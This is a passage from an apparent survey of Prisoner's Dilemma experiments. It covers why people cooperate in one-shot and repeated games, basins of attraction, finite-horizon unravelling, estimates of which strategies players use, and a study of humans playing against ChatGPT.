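Talk might increase cooperation because people make promises and want to keep them, or because it makes them feel part of a group. *The Threshold-of-the-Room Effect* reports an experiment in which subjects' cooperation could benefit either their own group or another one. When it benefited their own group, 79% cooperated after a discussion and 37% without one. When it benefited the other group, 30% cooperated after a discussion and 20% without one. When subjects discussed the problem believing that their own group would benefit, and then learned that the other group would,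 59% still cooperated. Promises to their own group can't fully explain the 59%, because keeping them would no longer help the people who had heard them.

*Encouraging cooperation* reports a test in which subjects discussed something other than the dilemma, so they had no occasion to make promises about it. Merely assigning people to groups had a fairly weak effect. Discussing an unrelated task that required coordination and had real consequences increased cooperation. The study attributes this increase to cooperative norms that the discussion brought to mind.

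### Caring about the other player's payoff

Perhaps people cooperate because they value the other player's earnings. In the standard example, a player who puts weight w on the other's payoff does better by cooperating with a defector if w is above 1/4, but with a cooperator only if w is above 2/3.

A player who is unsure what the other will do needs a weight somewhere in between. If the player expects cooperation with probability q, the threshold is

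w = (1 + q)/(4 − q),

which is 3/7 when q is one half. This is the standard example's case of a general formula in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, a paper from September 2026 about players who do not know how altruistic their partners are.

Modest altruism is enough to produce realistic cooperation rates. If people's weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, nobody values a stranger's dollar at more than 50 cents. In equilibrium, about 30% of them cooperate, those with weights above 0.35, and everyone correctly expects this. This cooperation rate is close to the estimate for the standard example.

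But this model gets the role of beliefs wrong. In the standard example, the threshold rises with q, so an altruist has more reason to cooperate with a likely defector than with a likely cooperator. Cooperating with a defector means giving up 1 to give the other player 4, while cooperating with a cooperator means giving up 2 to give them 3. The threshold rises with q in any game where T − R is larger than P − S, including three of the four games that Charness and colleagues used. In the fourth, T − R equals P − S.

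Their subjects did the opposite. After choosing, each guessed what share of the other players had cooperated and won $3 if the guess was close. Only 4% of those who guessed below 10% had cooperated themselves, compared with all 12 of those who guessed 90% or more. Among those whose guesses fell in between, the share who cooperated was close to the share they expected.

Players' choices may partly shape their guesses, since cooperators may assume that others are like them. Charness and colleagues therefore asked 199 people who had not played to guess the cooperation rates. Their guesses also rose with R, from 46% to 63%, so people expect the payoffs to affect what others do. This doesn't prove that expecting cooperation makes people cooperate, but simple altruism doesn't explain the link between guesses and choices unless more altruistic people are also more optimistic.

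#### Different weights when ahead and behind

A better model lets people care more about someone who has less than they do. Suppose a player maximises a weighted average of the two payoffs, with weight ρ on the other's payoff when ahead and σ when behind. In the standard example, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5(1 − ρ), which is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ρ is at least 2/5. Cooperating with a defector is worth 5σ, which is less than the 1 from mutual defection if σ is below 1/5. A player with ρ above 2/5 and σ below 1/5 therefore wants to do whatever the other does.

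Ghidoni and colleagues measured both weights before the dilemma by having subjects divide money between themselves and another person. Subjects whose ρ was 0.1 higher were about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round. The weight σ had no detectable effect. This is consistent with subjects who dislike taking advantage of a cooperator but feel little obligation to help someone who takes advantage of them.

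#### When beliefs decide the outcome

Even simple altruists may want to match each other's choices with some payoffs. In the game that Cooper and colleagues used, a player gains 200 by defecting on a cooperator but loses 350 by cooperating with a defector. Cooperating is a best reply to a cooperator if the player puts a weight of at least 1/4 on the other player's payoff, and to a defector if the weight is at least about 0.54. If everyone's weight lies between these figures, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting are both equilibria.

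*Social Preferences and Cooperation* proves that both equilibria can exist even when players share the same correct information about how altruism is distributed, so two equally altruistic groups could cooperate at very different rates. The paper also finds that cooperation can collapse when players lose confidence in their beliefs and plan for the worst. This makes sense in games like Cooper's, but in the standard example the threshold formula implies that pessimism would make an altruist more willing to cooperate.

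(The paper's result for known weights needs a correction. It has players with low weights cooperating when P − S is larger than T − R, but a selfish player still does better by defecting whatever the other does.)

### Different ways of reasoning

Other theorists leave preferences alone and change how players reason.

#### Capraro's cooperative equilibrium

In *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Capraro, 2013), players forecast what they would earn if everyone acted selfishly and what they would earn if everyone tried to act as a team, and they are guided by the better forecast. The selfish forecast is P. For the team forecast, a player assumes that the other might abandon the team with probability

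(T − R)/[(T − R) + (R − P)],

which compares the gain from defecting alone with the loss if both defect. In the standard example this is 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2. The player then expects 3 half of the time and 0 otherwise, for a forecast of 1.5. This beats the selfish forecast of 1.

Players next rule out any combination of strategies that gives either player less than 1.5, then play the equilibrium of the remaining game. Each would like to cooperate as little as possible, so both cooperate with probability 0.18, just often enough to earn 1.5 on average.

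The model has no adjustable parameters, so it is easy to test. For a game with payoffs of 20, 15, 5 and 0 cents, it predicts 50% cooperation, and Capraro reports observed rates of 58% and 65% under two descriptions of the game. It does worse on other data. In one of the games that Gächter and colleagues used, T is 800, R is 500, P is 400 and S is 180. The team forecast is 260, below the selfish forecast of 400, so the model predicts that nobody will cooperate, but between 28% and 56% of participants did, depending on the group.

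The model also exaggerates the effect of payoffs. It predicts that cooperation would rise from 39% to 75% when Charness and colleagues raised R from 5 to 6, but it actually rose from 51% to 60%.

#### Translucent players

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) suggests that people who intend to cooperate worry that others would notice if they changed their minds. In everyday life, others often notice guilt or hesitation, and people may still expect this in a laboratory where nobody can see them. Capraro and Halpern cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies.

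Suppose a player in the standard example expects the other to cooperate with probability q, but thinks that a decision to defect would be noticed with probability d, in which case the other would defect too. Cooperating is worth 3q. Defecting is worth 1 + 4q(1 − d). Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

4dq ≥ 1 + q.

A player who is certain that the other intends to cooperate needs a d of at least 1/2. If q is 1/2, d must be at least 3/4, and if q is below 1/3, no value of d is enough.

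Unlike simple altruism, this model correctly predicts that people who expect more cooperation will cooperate more. But it requires surprisingly strong beliefs about detection, especially for people at separate computers, and sometimes even certainty of detection isn't enough to justify cooperating. In the game with R = 3 that Charness and colleagues used, a player who was sure of detection would get 2 by defecting and expect 1 + 2q from cooperating, so q would have to be at least 1/2. The cooperators guessed on average that only 47% of the others had cooperated, so some of them must have had another reason to cooperate.

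Capraro and Halpern mainly use the model to explain how cooperation changes with the payoffs and the number of players, and they do not measure d. Among other regularities, they set out to explain why larger groups cooperate more in public goods games. Jin and colleagues found inconsistent evidence for an effect of group size, so the effect the model predicts may not hold generally.

#### The highest α score

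Rong and Halpern's maximum perfect cooperative equilibrium selects the outcome with the highest α score, which measures how far both players exceed what they could get against a best-responding opponent. In all eight games that Gächter and colleagues used, that outcome is mutual cooperation. Everyone would cooperate if people played this equilibrium, but the cooperation rate never exceeded 64% in any game.

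The score predicts behavior better than the equilibrium built on it. Mutual cooperation scores R − P, its gain over mutual defection, and people do cooperate more when this gain is larger. But to predict actual cooperation rates, the theory would have to explain why some people follow it and cooperate while others defect.

### Confusion and learning

Some cooperators may not understand that defecting would earn them more. Much of the evidence for this comes from public goods games. Subjects typically start by contributing more than half of their endowments, then contribute steadily less as they repeat the game, as one would expect if they were learning.

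James Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion in a 1995 experiment. Some subjects played an ordinary public goods game, while others earned money according to how their score ranked against the rest of the group. The group had nothing to gain from contributions under the ranking rule, so Andreoni took them as a sign of confusion. About three quarters of subjects cooperated in the ordinary game, and Andreoni attributed this cooperation about equally to confusion and kindness. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban reached a similar estimate in 2002 by having people play with computers, which gain nothing from generosity. Their subjects still contributed about half as much as people in groups of humans.

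These experiments set a useful benchmark, but they may overstate how confused players are. A person who contributes when playing with a computer may understand the payoffs and be following a habit learned with people. The two-by-two table of a Prisoner's Dilemma is also easier to understand than a public goods game.

Subjects in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments also showed signs of confusion. In the eight-game experiments by Gächter and colleagues, cooperation declined from one game to the next. Further thought about the game can explain this decline, but disappointment with partners can't, because subjects learned nothing about what others had done. In the single-game experiment, the experimenters gave the two actions the neutral labels A and B and varied which one meant cooperating. Most subjects apparently expected their partner to choose A, whatever it meant.

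Experience seems to affect mainly the people who are undecided. Cooper and colleagues sorted their 40 subjects by how often they cooperated:

| Subjects who cooperated | First ten games | Last ten games |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the time | 15% | 12.5% |
| Exactly half of the time | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Less than half of the time | 62.5% | 85% |

The number of frequent cooperators barely fell, while nearly all of the undecided became frequent defectors. Even so, only one of the five frequent cooperators cooperated in all of the last ten games. The frequent defectors still cooperated 14% of the time, and there were so many of them that they accounted for more than half of the remaining cooperation. If those choices were mistakes, as Cooper and colleagues assume in their model, confusion explains more of the late cooperation than altruism does.

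Other evidence suggests that many cooperators know what they are doing. Gächter and colleagues required subjects to answer eight questions about each game's payoffs correctly before they could choose, and cooperation remained common. Capraro (2018) analysed 10,951 one-shot choices by 7,322 people who had all passed four comprehension questions, and found that women cooperated more than men. Random errors by people who understood the game would not obviously produce such a difference. (Mengel found no difference on average, but found that women cooperated more than the average man when risk was low and less when it was high.)

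Charness and colleagues also compared subjects' cooperation with their scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Among subjects with the same beliefs about others, an extra 100 points was associated with a cooperation rate about 3 percentage points higher. If cooperation were mostly a failure to understand the game, high scorers should have cooperated less.

Subjects may cooperate out of both confusion and kindness, and a falling cooperation rate doesn't distinguish the two well, because people who want to cooperate only with cooperators will also stop after meeting enough defectors. Ghidoni and colleagues found that subjects were more likely to cooperate after a partner had cooperated, even when they could never meet that partner again.

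### Money and preferences

An experimenter can control how much money subjects get, but not how much they value each outcome. Suppose a subject in the standard example has a ρ of 1/2 and a σ of 0. The table shows how much money the subject earns in each outcome and how much the subject values that outcome.

| Outcome for the subject | Money | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Defects on a cooperator | 5 | 2.5 |
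| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 0 |

A subject may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. When two such subjects play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If they cooperate, they don't violate the prediction that players will defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because their preferences make it a different game.

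The objection is correct, and it preserves a central claim of non-cooperative theory, that players do not choose strictly dominated strategies. But if someone who cooperates must have preferred to, no choice in a one-shot experiment could ever count against the theory. The experiments do refute the combination of that claim with the assumption that people care only about their own money.

Equilibrium theory can still make testable predictions if researchers measure preferences separately. The weights that Ghidoni and colleagues measured beforehand predicted who would cooperate. Preferences should also lead to consistent choices across games. In the eight-game experiments by Gächter and colleagues, 31% of the students cooperated in some game but defected in another that differed only in having a lower temptation payoff. Their preferences can't explain this unless their beliefs also changed,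 so the theory must allow for mistakes.

The large effect of non-binding discussion on cooperation also supports the view that many subjects prefer to cooperate if the other player does. Discussion can make these subjects more confident that the other player will cooperate, but it can't change the best choice in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. The evidence isn't conclusive, because discussion may also change how much people care about each other.

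Even with the right preferences, one-shot play often fails to be an equilibrium, because equilibrium requires players who rely on beliefs about one another to hold roughly accurate ones. Charness and colleagues found that 51% of subjects cooperated in their game with R = 5. On average, cooperators had guessed that 65% would cooperate, while defectors had guessed 30%. Both groups may have chosen sensibly given their expectations, but they were judging the same population, so those expectations could not both have been right.

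## Experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

When a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, experiments can show which kind people reach. Experienced subjects rarely cooperate when cooperation can't be an equilibrium. When it can, they cooperate a great deal in some games and hardly at all in others, depending mostly on how risky it is to cooperate.

### How to create δ in a laboratory

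No experiment can go on forever, so in 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan ended each game after a random number of rounds. Subjects know the probability δ that another round will follow, and they earn the sum of their payoffs from all the rounds they play, so δ works as it does in the theory. In most recent experiments, when one supergame ends, subjects start another with a new partner.

The method works as intended only if subjects understand δ, believe it and don't mind risk much. Pedro Dal Bó checked their understanding in a 2005 experiment by asking how many rounds they expected a game to last. When δ was 1/2, 71% correctly answered 2. When δ was 3/4, 56% correctly answered 4, and the average guess was 3.81.

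Reinhard Selten and colleagues doubted that subjects could believe in a constant δ, because everyone knows that an experiment must end eventually, and backward induction could start from that end. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that backward induction needs a point at which subjects are sure no further round is possible, and that even if subjects reached that point, they would have no reason to be sure. They accept that a subject's estimate of δ may differ from the announced value. Comparisons between high and low δ are therefore more reliable than tests of an exact threshold.

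Sherstyuk, Tari and Saijo tested the effect of risk in 2013 by paying some subjects for every round and others only for the last. Round t is the last with probability (1 − δ)δᵗ⁻¹, so both rules give later rounds the same relative weight. The incentives therefore differ only for subjects who are not risk-neutral. Behaviour was similar under the two rules.

### Why early experiments found little effect

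Roth and Murnighan's subjects played only one supergame at each δ, against a programmed opponent. The payoffs were equivalent to those in the game of the two caps, in which Grim sustains cooperation if δ is at least 1/3. Cooperation in the first round rose only a little with δ, and in a 1983 follow-up study it was lower at the highest δ than at the middle one. Roth still called the evidence equivocal in 1995.

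Experimenters later began to let subjects play many supergames under the same conditions. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers of this kind, with 32 combinations of δ and payoffs, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. From these data they estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's subjects | 19% | 30% | 36% |
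| Estimate for the 1st supergame | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate for the 7th supergame | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate for the 15th supergame | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Inexperienced subjects in the newer experiments respond to δ about as weakly as subjects did in 1978. The large effect appears only with practice. (The 1978 rates may be lower overall because the subjects faced programmed opponents and competed for a prize for the best player.)

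Experience also strengthens the link between cooperation and equilibrium. In the first supergame of the pooled data, 34% of subjects cooperated in the opening round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 51% did when it could. By the seventh supergame, the figures were 14% and 49%. The gap grew because subjects learned to defect in games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, while cooperation in the other games barely changed.

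The first group includes one-shot games, so part of this contrast comes from whether the game was repeated at all. But repeated games in which δ is too low seem to end up with similarly little cooperation. In the one such game that Dal Bó and Fréchette ran themselves, subjects cooperated in only about 10% of their choices. Nearly three quarters of the pooled subjects come from Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments, but they report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

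Dal Bó's 2005 experiment was a more delicate test, comparing two slightly different sets of payoffs with δ at 1/2. In equilibrium, the first set allowed players to cooperate in every round, while the second allowed them only to take turns exploiting each other. Subjects cooperated with each other more often under the first set and showed some signs of turn-taking under the second.

The equilibrium condition is a poor predictor of how much subjects cooperate, though. All the games with δ of 3/4 or more have cooperative equilibria, but the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round of the seventh supergame ranged from 0% to 87% across these games. These results contradict the common assumption among economists that firms or people will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

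### Risk dominance and the basin of attraction

The loss from cooperating with a defector, ℓ, partly explains why cooperation rates differ between experiments. Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list two experiments with δ = 3/4 and similar gains from defecting on a cooperator (g = 0.4 and g = 0.5). Subjects cooperated in 65% of their choices in the first, where ℓ was 0.4, and in 5% in the second, where ℓ was 3.5. The equilibrium threshold for δ, g/(1 + g), doesn't include ℓ because it assumes that the partner uses Grim and so won't defect first, but real players can't be sure of that.

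To see how much the uncertainty matters, suppose that each player in the standard example considers only two strategies, Grim and always defecting. With δ at 3/4, Row can expect the following totals:

| | Column uses Grim | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row uses Grim** | 12 | 3 |
| **Row always defects** | 8 | 4 |

Each strategy is the best response to itself, so Row's choice depends on what Column is likely to do. If Column uses Grim with probability p, Grim gives Row 12p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 9p, and always defecting gives 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p. Grim is better if p is above 0.2.

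This figure is the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, the share of possible beliefs for which always defecting is the better choice. In units of R − P, a Grim player who meets another Grim player gains 1/(1 − δ) − (1 + g) compared with always defecting. One who meets a defector loses ℓ. The two balance when p equals

(1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

If δ is below the equilibrium threshold, always defecting is better at every p, and the basin has size 1.

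Harsanyi and Selten called a strategy risk dominant if it is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to choose either strategy. For Grim, this means that the gain has to be at least as large as the loss, which is true when

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

In the standard example, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5, so the threshold is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player needs to be more than 50% confident that the partner will cooperate to attempt it. The basin shrinks from 1 at δ = 0.5 to 0.5 at δ = 0.6, 0.2 at δ = 0.75 and 0.06 at δ = 0.9.

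Replacing Grim with tit-for-tat would give the same figures, because each strategy always cooperates with a copy of itself and loses only the first round to a defector. The calculation is a considerable simplification because it leaves out many other possible strategies.

Kagel and Schley ran an experiment in 2013 with the same g, ℓ and δ as in the table above. Their 114 subjects cooperated in 48% of their choices. Grim would have been a better choice than always defecting if even 24% of subjects had used it, so many of the subjects who defected were probably too pessimistic or hadn't thought about later rounds.

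### How well these measures predict cooperation

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 supergames each. The experimenters fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied R and δ to create six games. The cooperation rates below cover all rounds.

| R | δ needed for equilibrium | δ needed for risk dominance | δ = 1/2: basin, cooperation | δ = 3/4: basin, cooperation |
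|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1, 10% | 0.81, 20% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.72, 18% | 0.27, 59% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.38, 35% | 0.16, 76% |

In two of these games, cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and subjects cooperated about 20% of the time. Cooperation can also be low when it is risk dominant. The rate was only 35% when R was 48 and δ was 1/2. Cooperation rises almost steadily as the basin shrinks, so the size of the basin accounts for the pattern better than whether cooperation is risk dominant.

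The pooled data look similar. By the seventh supergame, 56% of subjects cooperated in the first round when cooperation was risk dominant, and 16% did when it wasn't. By the fifteenth, the figures were 63% and 20%. At that point, in games where cooperation was risk dominant, a 0.1 decrease in the size of the basin was associated with about 11 percentage points more cooperation. In the other games, the size of the basin no longer had a clear effect.

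The distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold also predicts cooperation well. This distance and the size of the basin of attraction were so closely correlated in the available games that Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell which measure was better. They prefer the basin measure on theoretical grounds.

Neither measure predicts cooperation rates precisely. Two experiments in Heller and Tubul's list had basins of 0.22 and 0.23, close to the 0.2 in Kagel and Schley's experiment, but their cooperation rates were 33% and 31%, compared with 48% in Kagel and Schley's. When Dal Bó and Fréchette ran the game with R at 48 and δ at 3/4 again in a later experiment, the cooperation rate was 62%, compared with 76% the first time.

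Some of this scatter may come from luck early in a session. In the pooled data, subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to open a supergame with cooperation if their partner in the previous one had done so, even though they usually had a new partner. They were also 6 points more likely to open with cooperation if the previous supergame had lasted 15 rounds rather than 5. Subjects seem to revise their beliefs about other people, and perhaps about the value of cooperating, after every game, so two similar groups could end up behaving very differently if their beliefs start close to the edge of the basin.

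The ability to learn may also affect cooperation. Eugenio Proto and colleagues sorted subjects into two groups by their scores on an intelligence test. When δ was high, the groups behaved alike in the first supergame, but the high scorers then learned to cooperate and the groups' behavior diverged. However, Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence in the wider literature that intelligence, gender or attitudes to risk had a systematic effect on cooperation where it could be an equilibrium.

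#### Tests with larger groups

Most of the evidence for the basin came from experiments that its proponents analysed afterwards. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to test the basin in groups that succeed only if everyone cooperates. Each player therefore needs all of the others to use Grim. Suppose the chance of this has to be at least 0.2, as in the standard example. A single partner must then use Grim with probability at least 0.2, while three partners who decide independently must each use it with probability at least 0.585, because 0.585³ is about 0.2.

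The measure predicts that increasing the group from two players to four will sharply reduce cooperation, and it did. Boczoń and colleagues also increased the group size while lowering the temptation to defect, so that the two changes cancelled out in the formula, and cooperation didn't change significantly. These results support the measure more strongly than a correlation could. But with more than two players, the measure predicted cooperation later in a supergame better than it predicted first-round choices, which it predicted poorly.

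In another version, a group of four needed only two cooperators to succeed, so the players had to work out which of them could free-ride. As the theory predicted, cooperation was lower than in the ordinary two-player game, where both players must cooperate.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, 2025) studied groups of two, three, four, six and nine people who could change their actions at any moment. The payoffs kept the equilibrium threshold the same for every group size. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, but it fell less when the payoffs already discouraged cooperation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the fall to greater uncertainty about the other players. That is the most natural explanation, although larger groups also contain more people who might defect by mistake.

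Subjects cooperated much less when they could choose intermediate levels of cooperation. The experimenters had expected that this option might let people build up trust gradually. Small steps limit what a player can lose, but they apparently also make it easy to cooperate slightly less than the others and start a decline in cooperation.

Changing the order of moves can also reduce uncertainty, without changing the payoffs or group size. In *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, Ghidoni and Suetens had one player move before the other in each round. The second player sees the first player's move and so faces no such uncertainty, while the condition for a cooperative equilibrium stays the same. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, experiments confirm that the order of moves affects cooperation as this reasoning implies.

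#### Talking before a repeated game

Players who can talk can tell each other which equilibrium they intend to play. In one of Boczoń and colleagues' games, fewer than 1% of subjects opened with cooperation when they couldn't talk, and 95% did after a free-form chat, which made the basin irrelevant. The effect vanished when the experimenters lowered δ until cooperation was only just an equilibrium. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had people play supergames with ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) at δ = 0.8. Both sides cooperated in 45% of rounds without chat and in 81% when they exchanged messages once, before the first round. Chatting before every round raised this only to 83%. ChatGPT opened with cooperation at least 89% of the time with or without chat, so the increase came from the people. Pairs of humans who chatted before every round both cooperated in 69% of rounds. In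 the games with ChatGPT, players who had promised conditional cooperation kept their word at least 94% of the time, but those who had threatened to punish a defection did so only half of the time. The subjects who chatted with ChatGPT were students at a different British university from those who could not chat, which could have affected the comparison but is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 percentage points.

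### Games with a known last round

Backward induction predicts that selfish players who know which round is last will defect from the start, however long the game is. Dal Bó (2005) found less cooperation in such games than in randomly ending games with the same expected length, as the theory implies, but still found some. Lugovskyy and colleagues later made the comparison using public goods games and found no difference in the overall level of contributions, only a steeper fall towards the end when subjects knew which round was last.

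Researchers had also disagreed about how experience changes play. Selten and Stoecker reported in 1986 that subjects learned to defect earlier, while Andreoni and Miller reported in 1993 that they learned to defect later. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed the choices of 340 subjects in five older experiments and added a new experiment to find out why the results differed.

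#### Why longer games start with more cooperation

In the older experiments, people cooperated more at the start of longer games. A common explanation is that backward induction takes more steps in a longer game, so fewer people manage it. But a longer game also makes cooperation more valuable. A Grim player can lose only one round to a defector, whatever the length, while the gain from cooperating with another Grim player grows with every additional round. The basin of attraction for a game of H rounds is

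ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g).

This again compares only Grim and always defecting, although cooperating until the last round and then defecting would do even better against a Grim player. In the standard example with ten rounds, the basin is 0.5/8.5, or about 0.06.

To separate the two explanations, Embrey and colleagues used an easy game and a difficult one. Both had R = 51 and P = 39. The easy game had T = 63 and S = 22, while the difficult game had T = 87 and S = 5. Subjects played 20 or 30 supergames of either four or eight rounds. The four-round easy game and the eight-round difficult game have the same basin of attraction, but backward induction takes twice as many steps in the eight-round game.

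| Game | Basin | First-round cooperation, supergames 1–15 | Supergames 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, supergames 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1 | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% |

First-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the two games with equal basins. This is good evidence that longer games begin more cooperatively because there is more to gain, not mainly because they are harder to think through.

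#### How cooperation unravels

With practice, subjects came to use what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of 6 cooperates for five rounds unless someone defects, and defects from round 6 on. In the new experiment, the share of play consistent with some threshold strategy rose from 60% in the first supergame to 85% in the last. In the older experiments, it rose from 52% to 79%.

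The best reply to a player with a threshold of 6 is a threshold of 5, the best reply to that is 4, and so on, as in backward induction. Subjects moved in this direction, but slowly. In the easy game with eight rounds, among pairs who got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down became earlier by about one round for every ten supergames.

Meanwhile, subjects were learning not to defect early. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. As they settle on a threshold, they stop defecting in the first few rounds, which delays the average first defection even while the thresholds are falling. The older studies reached opposite conclusions because the payoffs and the length of the game determined which change was faster.

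Thirty supergames are too few to show the long-run level of cooperation, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated longer play. In the easy eight-round game, some early-round cooperation remained after 1,000 simulated supergames, though it was still declining. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. This forecast is somewhat doubtful for the difficult eight-round game, because first-round cooperation there was higher in the second half of the actual experiment than in the first.

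When the simulated subjects from the easy game played the difficult one, their cooperation collapsed within 50 supergames. The payoffs, rather than differences between the subjects, therefore seem to determine how fast cooperation unravels. In the easy game, a player who sets a threshold a round or two too late loses very little and so has little reason to change. This fits the theory that players ignore small gains. The evidence is weaker for the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which selfish players imitate a few committed cooperators, because removing the most cooperative subjects from the simulations sped up the decline only slightly.

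### Which strategies people use

An experimenter sees only the actions that subjects take in the histories they reach, so cannot tell a Grim player from a tit-for-tat player until someone defects. This problem is worst when cooperation is high. When players could chat in Anwar and Georgalos' games with ChatGPT, fewer than one round in six came after a defection.

In their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate how common different strategies are, starting from a list of candidates. They assume that each subject uses one of these strategies in every supergame and occasionally makes a mistake. They then find the strategy shares and mistake rate that make the observed choices most likely. If the list omits a popular strategy, the method assigns its users to the most similar listed strategy.

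Another approach is to ask subjects for their strategies. In some experiments, subjects play normally for a while, then write down a strategy, which a computer eventually plays for them. The table shows results from both methods for two games from the 2011 experiment, with δ = 3/4. Different subjects took part in the two studies. A suspicious tit-for-tat player defects in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

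| Game and method | Always defect | Grim | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32, estimated from choices | 66% | 0% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| R = 32, written by subjects | 47% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 2% | 19% |
| R = 48, estimated from choices | 0% | 2% | 55% | 0% | 2% | 41% |
| R = 48, written by subjects | 12% | 35% | 30% | 0% | 8% | 15% |

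Both methods show far more defectors when R is low, but they give different results for how cooperative subjects would punish. When R is 48, the estimates include almost no Grim players, but more than a third of subjects wrote down Grim when asked. The split between Grim and tit-for-tat is therefore much less certain than the split between cooperators and defectors.

Always defecting, Grim and tit-for-tat together made up more than half of the strategies in 15 of 17 games from several papers, and at least 70% in 11 of them. Few subjects cooperated unconditionally, and win-stay lose-shift was never common, despite its success in simulations. Most people who cooperate are thus prepared to punish defection, and this threat is what makes cooperation an equilibrium. Many of them use tit-for-tat, although its punishments are generally not credible in the sense of subgame perfection.

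#### The dispute over randomising

Yves Breitmoser, later with Teresa Backhaus, interpreted the same data differently. They agree that about 30% of subjects almost always defect and that most behaviour depends only on the previous round. But they think the rest all use a "semi-grim" strategy, rather than dividing into Grim players, tit-for-tat players and so on. These subjects nearly always cooperate after both players cooperated, nearly always defect after both defected, and cooperate with a probability of about 35% if only one did.

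Dal Bó and Fréchette objected that five non-random strategies matched every choice in 84% of play in supergames after the fourth that lasted more than one round, and in 79% when supergames lasted more than two rounds. These figures are less decisive than they seem because many games consist entirely of mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and a semi-grim player would usually make the same choices in those games.

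Heller and Tubul tried to settle the question without choosing the strategies in advance. For each of 1,734 subjects, they calculated how often the subject cooperated in first rounds and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They then had a standard algorithm sort the subjects into groups with similar figures. Five groups fitted well:

| Group resembles | Share of subjects | Main departure from the pure strategy |
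|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 30% | Defects slightly less after cooperating |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | Sometimes repeats its own last action instead of the partner's |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 20% | Same as tit-for-tat |
| Grim | 20% | Sometimes defects first, and sometimes forgives |
| Always cooperate | 5% | Cooperates somewhat less after a defection |

These groups are close to Dal Bó and Fréchette's five strategies, but subjects depart from those strategies systematically as well as through random mistakes. Heller and Tubul score predictions on a scale where 0% is a coin toss and 100% is the best forecast possible from each subject's own five figures. The pure strategies with random mistakes score 78%, and the five groups score 85%. The groups benefit from having more adjustable parameters, but allowing all 32 pure strategies that look back one round, each with its own rate of mistakes,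 raises the pure strategies' score only to 81%. The five groups also predict better than the semi-grim account.

The grouping can still exaggerate how different people are. A third of the subjects did not experience all four outcomes, and others met some of them only a few times. Someone who cooperates 35% of the time after a lone defection, and faces that situation twice, has a 42% chance of defecting both times and looking like a strict punisher. Heller and Tubul's results make it unlikely that all cooperators use the same semi-grim strategy, but some individuals may well randomise.

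The share of subjects in each group also varies with the game. When the basin of attraction is close to 0, about 65% of subjects belong to the groups that resemble tit-for-tat and always cooperating. When it is close to 1, about 90% belong to the groups that resemble always defecting and suspicious tit-for-tat. The Grim-like group earns relatively high payoffs at both extremes, because its members cooperate with cooperators and lose little to anyone else.

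## Separating cooperative motives from self-interested equilibrium play

A tit-for-tat player who returns a partner's cooperation may be protecting future earnings or repaying a kindness, and the choices often look the same. In the standard example with δ at 3/4, a selfish player who faces a Grim player cooperates in every round. So does a player who strongly dislikes taking advantage of cooperators, but that player would still cooperate if δ fell to 0. To tell these motives apart, experimenters have to remove one of them or measure it separately.

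### A computer that plays Grim

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer and told them it would use Grim. The computer kept no money, so subjects had nobody to be generous to. They had to pass a quiz on the rules, and the screen reminded them in every round what the computer would do, so they also had little reason to doubt its strategy. They only had to compare the gain from defecting now with the earnings they would lose later.

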